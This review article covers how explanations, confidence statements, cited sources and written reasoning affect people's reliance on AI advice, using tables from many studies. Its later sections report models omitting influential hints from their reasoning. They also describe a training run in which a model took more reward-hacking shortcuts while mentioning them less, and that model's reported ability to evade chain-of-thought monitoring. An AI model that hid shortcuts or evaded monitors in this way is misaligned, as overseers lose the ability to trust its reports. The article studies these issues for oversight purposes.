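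Feedback may also have made stated confidence matter less in the studies by Marusich and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Bansal and colleagues. Participants were told after every decision whether they had been right, so they could quickly learn how good the model was. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. An inspector who waits months to find out about a hazard, or never finds out, has to depend more on what the display shows.

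Which aid looks better can depend on what a study measures. Papantonis and Belle's explanations would look like a failure in a study that measured only accuracy and a clear success in one that measured only understanding. Accuracy matters more to someone deciding a single case, while understanding matters more to someone who has to check a model for unfair rules or explain a refusal to an applicant, even if it doesn't improve the decision.

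Most of these tasks also treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone with no opinion of their own should then accept the more likely answer whether its probability is 55% or 95%, so knowing the model's confidence doesn't help them. The inspector needs a probability of at least 90% to act, so knowing the error can help them even if they have no opinion of their own about the hazard. Marusich and colleagues cite several studies of weather forecasts in which people made better decisions when they saw a probability, such as the chance of rain, than when they saw only a forecast of rain or no rain. Experiments that score only the number of right answers are therefore likely to underestimate how much showing uncertainty can help when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

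## When explanations help people follow good advice and reject bad advice

### The pooled evidence

Experiments on explanations often disagree, so it helps to start with averages over many of them. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons (effect sizes) from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

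Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and noted that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence led to complementary performance.

The self-updating meta-analysis of October 2026, which covers generative AI, seems more encouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues found greater augmentation in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They report no such link between explanations and complementary performance, and they would presumably have mentioned one, since they report that dividing the work between person and AI was linked to both outcomes. A link with complementary performance would also have been harder to detect, because only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, compared with 451 that measured augmentation.

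The two meta-analyses are compatible, because an explanation that leads people to follow a good machine more often will raise their score above what they get unaided but not above the machine's.

The link between explanations and augmentation may not be causal. Augmentation includes any gain from the AI's answer itself, and it was greater when the AI was stronger than the people. Suppose that a strong AI's answer improves performance by 0.7 standard deviations and a weaker AI's by 0.3, and that explanations have no effect. If 40 of 50 experiments with a strong AI include explanations, but only 20 of 50 with a weaker one do, the average gain is about 0.57 with explanations and 0.40 without. Explanations would seem to help only because they were more often paired with a strong AI. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic of the experiments separately, didn't correct for the number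 of tests, and treat these results as ideas for future experiments.

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 average is low because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. The table shows their estimates of complementary performance in standard deviations. A positive number means that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone.

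| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanation. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, an inspector who repeatedly saw scores turn out wrong when the explanation said that reading c had lowered them would learn to distrust explanations that cite reading c.

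The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, its interval includes zero, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback. When people do well with both feedback and explanations, the explanations may not be the reason. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, people who received feedback did better than both the AI and unaided people, and they did about as well without explanations as with them.

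### How more agreement can lower accuracy

An average gain or loss combines cases where the advice is right with cases where it is wrong. Suppose a machine advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 70 of them. The table shows how often an imaginary person follows the advice before and after the designer adds explanations.

| | Machine right (70 cases) | Machine wrong (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
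| **Person follows** | 56, then 59 | 9, then 18 |
| **Person rejects** | 14, then 11 | 21, then 12 |

The explanations raise agreement with the AI from 65 cases to 77 but lower the number of correct decisions from 77 to 71. People follow good advice in 59 cases instead of 56, which is three fewer cases of under-reliance, and reject bad advice in 12 cases instead of 21, which is nine more cases of over-reliance.

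In general, if the machine is right with probability p, the change in accuracy is

p × Δr − (1 − p) × Δw

where Δr is the increase in how often the person follows right advice and Δw is the increase for wrong advice. With p = 0.7, accuracy falls if Δw is more than 2⅓ times Δr. With p = 0.95, Δw would have to be more than 19 times Δr, so persuading people to agree with a very accurate machine will nearly always raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it fails. The exception that matters in practice is when the machine's few errors are much more costly than the person's.

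### Whether people can check the answer

An explanation could help people both follow good advice and reject bad advice if it let them check whether the advice was right. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow this check. For example, a line drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can trace it to the exit. A chart of SHAP values for a prediction of someone's income is a poor explanation by this standard, since it doesn't show what the person actually earns.

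Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations help only when they meet Fok and Weld's standard, because an explanation can also help people who use the available evidence imprecisely. The standard is still useful for guessing which explanations will expose errors.

Checking also takes effort. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat over-reliance as a choice that depends on costs and benefits. People relied less on wrong advice when explanations were easier to understand, and they engaged with explanations more often when good performance earned a reward. In rough terms, checking is worthwhile if

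cost of checking < chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake

Suppose that one piece of advice in five is wrong, a check always reveals the error, and following wrong advice wastes ten minutes. A check then saves two minutes on average, before counting the time it takes, so a reasonable person would skip a three-minute check but do one that an explanation had shortened to 30 seconds. An explanation that merely makes the machine seem more reliable makes the person less likely to check, because it lowers their estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong.

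Two experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* show how much the task can matter. In one, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. In the other, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six of the ten items. "Corrected" in the table means people rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one.

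| Task and support | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Puzzles, answer and AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

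On the logic questions, the AI-written explanations reduced both kinds of error and raised people's accuracy well above the AI's own 60%. On the puzzles, nothing added to the AI's answer significantly changed accuracy. People corrected wrong answers least often with the AI-written explanations, though that difference could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that people can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but must translate a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes before comparing it. But the two tasks also used different AI models, so the explanations may have been better for the logic questions. Even with the best support, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

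Casolin and colleagues' own experiment, with 274 people, was less favourable to explanations. People identified birds with the help of a reference photograph of each species, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on 7 of 12 birds, and nobody received feedback. Some people also saw highlights on the photograph, two similar photographs from the training data, or those two photographs with highlights.

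| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Switched to right advice | Kept right answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Highlighted similar photographs | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

All four groups were more accurate than the AI, which was right 58% of the time, but no kind of explanation made people more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone. Similar photographs seemed to make the AI's answers easier to predict, but people who saw them also relied more on wrong advice. These photographs had no species labels, so a similar-looking bird could make a wrong answer more convincing without giving people any way to check it. People could already check answers better against the reference photographs, which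 may be why the group without explanations did so well.

### Expertise and visible evidence

Explanations can also help by pointing to evidence people can see for themselves. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 Siemens factory workers to find defects in 200 images of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and about half also saw a heatmap of the areas that looked suspicious or mattered most to the score.

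| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two success rates, one for images with a defect or lesion and one for images without. Only 14% of the images had a defect or lesion, so with ordinary accuracy people could score well just by approving everything.

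In the factory, heatmaps reduced the median error rate to a fifth of what it was with the score alone. The mean error rate fell to about a third, from 11.4% to 3.7%. Workers with heatmaps took no longer per image, and 73% of them did better than the AI alone, whose balanced accuracy was 95.6%.

The radiologists' results are more mixed. Heatmaps made the radiologists more accurate overall but slightly less likely to reject wrong advice. The AI's published success rates imply that it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. On that basis, the average radiologist with heatmaps gained about 4.4 correct decisions by agreeing more often with right advice, and lost about 0.3 by agreeing more often with wrong advice. The gain outweighed the loss largely because the AI was usually right. Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms.

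The AI alone made the most correct decisions, 45 out of 50 compared with about 39.5 for radiologists with heatmaps. But it found only 71.4% of the lesions, while the radiologists found 90.4%. Missing a lesion is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so the radiologists' decisions may have been better for patients despite including more errors.

When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. Expertise alone therefore doesn't explain why the heatmaps worked so well. Both groups could compare the circuit board with a picture of a faultless one. Once the heatmap showed them where to look, even beginners could see that a component was missing or that the AI had flagged a speck of dust. The radiologists, by contrast, had to interpret a highlighted shadow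 on an X-ray, with no image of the same chest without a lesion to compare it with.

The evidence about rejecting wrong advice is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants, because the AI was wrong on only about five images in each task. Different images might have produced a different pattern. The factory result is still unusually relevant to real work, because the people, products and time limit all came from the actual job.

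### More confidence without more accuracy

The visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* are also a clear example of explanations failing. In the three-step experiment from the previous section, 27 students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at each step. The explanation was either text or a heatmap.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
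|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation (p = 0.010), which did not improve their accuracy further (p = 0.960). When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

Confidence rose modestly, and some of the rise could have come from having more time to think, since everyone saw an explanation at the third step. A sample of 27 is also too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge explanations by how sure people feel. An inspector who becomes surer of a doubtful score has less reason to repeat a measurement or ask a colleague.

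In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for ways explanations could do harm. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half also saw a chart of SHAP values. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and gave no feedback.

Advice this poor does damage whenever people take it seriously. On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about 1.0 times out of 12, and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how much responsibility it had for the decisions. The results fit a story with two opposing parts:

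- People who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes than others who trusted it equally and gave it equal responsibility.
- But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and give it more responsibility, and both of these went with more harmful changes.

The second effect was larger, so on balance people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful changes. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage over-reliance by making an AI seem competent and accountable.

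The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility after the decisions, and people who have just followed an AI many times may say they trust it because that would make sense of what they did. In the direct comparison, the correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance with 200 people, and the correlation with helpful changes was only 0.039. So the experiment gives little reason to think the charts did much harm, and even less to think they helped.

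### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

If people over-rely on advice because they don't think for themselves, asking them to decide first might help. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested this with 298 people, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Half of them saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing it. Some people in each half also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction. The simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, and nobody learned during the task whether their own answers were right.

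Deciding first made people more likely to accept wrong advice (p = 0.001). The estimated effect multiplies the odds of accepting it by about 1.6, which would raise a 40% chance to about 51%. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second opinion. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the size of the effect may depend on the particular students those predictions were about.

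Earlier research found the opposite. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, and another in which it made veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with an AI. The best workflow therefore probably depends on the task. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided first. If deciding first changes how people treat advice, those experiments may not show what happens in workplaces where the AI's answer appears first.

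The explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance, but they listed only facts that supported the prediction, so they could never give people a direct reason to doubt it. They did affect how much people said they trusted the AI. Among people who saw explanations, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 for those who decided before seeing the prediction and 3.09 for those who saw it immediately. Without explanations, the figures were 3.20 and 3.25. Trust was only weakly related to how often people agreed with the AI (a correlation of 0.25), so asking users about their trust would not have revealed how the workflow affected their decisions.

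### Adapting explanations to the person's trust

Another approach is to give different explanations to people who make different mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

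Trust predicted what people did next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of right ones, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried two kinds of explanation:

- When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer.
- When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong.

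*Inappropriate reliance* was the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of right advice that they rejected, counting only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Supporting reasons reduced this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task and on whether the AI's confidence was calibrated. Reasons for doubt reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. Accuracy improved in both situations. The effects were smaller across all disagreements because the AI behaved as usual when trust was moderate.

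The fall in this total is more informative than the gain in accuracy, because it means that people became better at telling right advice from wrong. If supporting reasons had simply made people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, people would have rejected right advice 10 points less often and accepted wrong advice 10 points more often, leaving the total unchanged.

Always showing the same explanations worked less well. Doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting reasons. When the AI was overconfident, always showing reasons for doubt made laypeople with high trust less accurate than showing no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining explanations that are always there.

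These results call for caution for several reasons. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to conditions at random, but trust changed during the session, partly in response to the explanations, so the low-trust moments in one condition may have involved different kinds of people from those in another. People who saw supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. The wait itself may have mattered, because a forced ten-second wait with no explanation reduced over-reliance among people with high trust in a separate test. Where a wait works, it is much simpler than writing a second set of explanations.

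The method also depends on knowing how much a person trusts the AI at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from people's behaviour during the task, but none of their methods could identify high and low trust accurately enough. For now, the system would have to keep asking users how much they trust it. That is reasonable in an experiment with 30 problems but would quickly annoy an inspector who sees hundreds of scores a week.

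## Explanations and stated uncertainty from language models

Some of the explanations in the previous section came from *language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. SHAP software calculates an explanation from a model's behaviour, whereas a language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by producing likely text. The explanation may therefore not describe what led to the answer.

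Suppose the inspector gives a language model today's readings and the site's file, and asks whether to act. The model answers yes, and its stated reason is that reading a is well above normal. That may be a good reason to act, but the answer may have depended instead on a note in the file in which a manager calls the site dangerous. In that case, the model might have answered yes even if a had been normal.

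The inspector could receive three different things under the name of an explanation:

- An *argument* gives reasons to think the answer is right. The inspector can check whether a really is above normal, and the argument can be sound even if it played no part in producing the answer.
- *Written reasoning*, or *chain of thought*, is text that the model produces before its answer and can draw on when answering. It may describe how the model reached the answer, but it can leave out things that influenced it.
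- A *source* is a link to a document outside the model. It doesn't show how the model reached the answer, but the inspector can check the answer against it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examines explanations that argue for an answer. For each of 12 factual questions with two possible answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph supporting each answer.

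### What arguments and sources do to readers

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they fixed its design and analysis in advance. Each of 308 people answered eight of the questions with help from a fictional language model that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. Participants did not learn which answers were right.

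| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to follow both the model's right answers and its wrong ones more often. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, but there was also less room for an increase. The experiment used questions that people in a pilot study got wrong more than half the time, so the wrong answers already seemed plausible.

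People's ratings are better evidence that they couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. When they saw only an explanation with the answer, they rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, again whether the model was right or wrong. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% when the model was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

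Sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. This fits the idea that an aid helps when it lets people verify the advice. A source can also contain facts that the reader doesn't have, so the theorem about redundant explanations doesn't apply. But when the sources came with an explanation, people followed wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer.

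Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong and sources were available, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who opened none. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may reflect how careful they were. The sources in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas an audit cited by Kim and colleagues found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in search engines based on language models. Bad sources could do harm even if nobody opens them, because some participants said that just having links made an answer more credible.

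Contradictions were another useful warning. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't (p = 0.002). The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions could have caused part of the difference. Editing out such contradictions would still remove a warning, as replacing the mismatched bird photographs would have.

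Questioning the model further didn't help much in a smaller study by the same researchers. They had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. People changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer:

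P(answer | question) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens in the answer, and every probability on the right also depends on the question. The result measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording. If it gives "nitrogen" a probability of 0.5 and "It is nitrogen" a probability of 0.3, neither figure shows that at least 80% of the probability is on nitrogen. When the model reasons in writing first, the final answer can also look almost certain simply because the reasoning has already stated it.

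Asking the same question several times avoids the problem of wording. The software samples randomly from the model's likely tokens, groups the answers by meaning and counts them. If seven of ten answers are nitrogen, the estimated confidence is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, just as refitted models can all produce the same wrong explanation.

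The simplest way to get a measure of a language model's confidence is to ask the model to state it, as a number or in a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". But the stated confidence is also generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers. With a phrase, readers also have to guess what probability it stands for.

Any of these measures might be well calibrated for one model or subject and badly calibrated for another, so designers have to check them against questions with known answers. The measures can probably capture something useful. *Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) cites research by Kadavath and colleagues in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Kim and colleagues describe earlier experiments that tried to convey uncertainty to readers by highlighting uncertain parts of a response or adding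 expressions of doubt. They report that some of these methods helped people rely on the right answers and others didn't.

If a response contains no sign of doubt, readers have to judge the model's confidence from the quality of its argument. The nearly identical ratings for right and wrong answers suggest that this doesn't work.

### Experts choosing between two AIs

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed people using confidence and explanations together. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams and worked with 16 AI systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the main part of the analysis, a team agreed on an answer to each question, saw two of the AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

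The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. A randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time, and at least one of a team's two AIs was right 77.6% of the time. The teams with AI answers therefore showed complementary performance, doing better than either the people or the AIs alone, though the question writers had deliberately written some questions to favor people and others to favor AIs.

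Players switched away from wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues in the question, which they could check immediately. The researchers didn't vary the explanations at random, so the better AIs may simply have cited more clues, or cited them on easier questions.

Confidence scores didn't strongly predict whether teams switched, and they were a poor way to choose between AIs. One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Gor and colleagues conclude that confidence is useful for comparing answers from the same AI but not for comparing different AIs. This makes sense if each AI's scores are on a different scale. An AI that is right on 60% of its "90%" answers is less reliable than one right on 80% of its "80%" answers, but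 a player who sees only the scores would choose the first.

When teams chose by confidence, they were right only slightly more than half the time (52.3% in the main text and 54.5% in an appendix). Judging by the appendix, they did this only about 11 times when the AIs disagreed, so those percentages are weak evidence. Choices based on an explanation were right in 83.3% of about 30 cases.

The players also judged explanations by the wrong features. The best predictors of whether an AI was right included how well its explanation showed it understood the question and how coherent its reasoning was. The players' choices were easier to predict from quotations and similar wording. Only grounding in evidence was a top predictor of both the AI's correctness and the players' choices. A language model rated understanding and coherence, which players in a timed contest may have found harder to judge.

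An AI's agreement with a team could also mislead the players. In the 31 cases where one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Across all cases where a team was wrong and an AI offered the right answer, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time.

### How much of the reasoning is written down

A model's written reasoning would be more useful than an argument for its answer if it reliably included whatever had influenced that answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to the question. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* gives the example of a prompt stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The model may then choose A and write reasoning that supports it without mentioning the professor.

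*CRoS* (2026) describes one version of the test. The researchers take questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint towards a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The score is

acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint's influence / all switches

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's test, the rate also varied by kind of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

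A person who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers, though the answers may also omit it simply because they are shorter.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, meaning it leaves out the hint but may describe other real influences. The paper measured how often at least one of several responses to the same question mentioned the hint. With 16 responses per question, the rate for a hint from a professor was nearly 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others.

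This is some evidence for incompleteness, but it is of little help to someone who reads only one response. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time, but a single response would still omit it 87% of the time.

A model's written reasoning may mention the right influences even though the model would have reached the same answer without it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore requires the question to affect the answer only through the written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests for this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking how they affect what the model writes next. If the inspector's model still answered yes after someone changed "a is well above normal" to "a is normal", the original sentence probably didn't produce the answer.

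Written reasoning may be least faithful when people most need it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness at the final step, where the model gives its answer, and found that it rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right, so even a reader who could detect it couldn't reliably use it to spot mistakes.

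### When training changes what the reasoning mentions

Training can unintentionally make written reasoning less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

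During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline.

To see what this means for a reader, suppose the model initially takes shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 tasks, that the number then rises by 26%, and that the reasoning never mentions a shortcut the model didn't take:

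| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 200 | 252 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 178 | 160 |
| Not mentioned | 22 | 92 |
| Chance that reasoning with no mention hides a shortcut | 2.7% | 10.9% |

Someone who counted only the mentions would think the model had improved slightly, when it was taking more shortcuts and hiding four times as many. Reasoning that mentions a shortcut is still good evidence that the model took one, but the lack of a mention is weaker evidence that it behaved well. How much weaker depends on the model's training, which the reader usually knows nothing about.

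Google still finds it useful to monitor written reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company as saying it avoids training directly against its monitors so that they can still detect problems. He also reports that Argon can often evade this monitoring when it has a reason to, but that this makes it worse at hard tasks. Written reasoning may therefore be more dependable when the model needs it to solve the problem.

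Training can also make reasoning more complete. Siegel and Turpin describe a method that trains models to mention the cues that influence them. Models trained this way still learned to exploit the cues, but they almost always disclosed this in their reasoning. If the inspector's model mentioned the manager's note as an influence on its answer, the inspector could remove the note and ask again.

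## Analysts, clinicians and planners using explained and uncertain advice

For most participants in the experiments so far, a wrong decision would have done little harm to anyone. Professionals have to answer for their decisions, and some of them pass a model's advice on to people who never see the model. For example, an intelligence analyst may use a model's output in a written assessment, which a minister may then use to decide whether to act.

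### What senior officials asked for

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues studied how the UK government should use intelligence assessments that draw on AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials, then gave 16 senior officials a fictional election-security crisis with assessments supposedly based in part on a machine-learning classifier.

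The officials examined the classifier's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm the findings. They generally trusted AI more to detect events than to identify causes. They would let its output start an investigation, but not justify high-stakes action by itself.

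That confirmation could come from a human source or an intercepted message, which can supply facts the model never had, but not from an explanation of the classifier, which would have come from the same model.

A few officials also wanted to know how the developers had trained and tested the model. Others couldn't follow the technical discussion, and one knew "so little about AI" that they didn't feel able to decide. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered approach: the assessment itself should make sense to any reader, with technical detail available on request. They also recommend:

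- standard terms for describing AI-related uncertainty, and guidance on when to mention that an assessment used AI;
- a review of what training analysts need;
- basic briefings on AI for decision-makers;
- short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings;
- a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems used in intelligence.

Presenting information in layers suits an audience with mixed expertise, but a doubt that could reverse the decision belongs in the top layer, as in the inspector's display. The exercise also had no right answer, so it can't show whether the officials' caution was justified or the extra information would have improved their decisions.

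### Likelihood and analytical confidence

UK analysts already describe uncertainty in two separate ways, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. The first is likelihood, which they express with a fixed set of terms called the *probability yardstick*:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
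| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The second is *analytical confidence*, rated high, moderate or low, which reflects how sound and stable the basis for the likelihood is. To rate it, analysts consider the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or changeable the situation is. A written statement then gives the specific sources of the remaining doubt and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

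Suppose the inspector receives two reports, each giving an 83% probability that the true score exceeds 55. The margins of error come from recent tests of the instruments in the first report and from guesses in the second. The likelihood is the same, but the first report deserves more analytical confidence. Both reports would use the term "highly likely", which also covers the 90% that the inspector needs in order to act. A reader with a threshold may therefore need the number as well as the term. The UK government avoids numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, but that reason is weaker when a well-tested model produced the probability.

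The standard doesn't mention AI, but a model's uncertainty could fit into its two categories, likelihood and analytical confidence. The analyst would combine a calibrated probability that the output is right with other evidence to judge the likelihood. Doubts about that probability, for instance because the case is unlike the training data, would lower analytical confidence. An explanation would help the analyst set the confidence rating. If it showed that a classifier had labelled a group of accounts as foreign agents mainly because of their time zone, the analyst would have a reason to lower the rating. An uncertainty attribution fits the written statement particularly well: "Most of the doubt comes from reading a, and measuring it again could resolve this."

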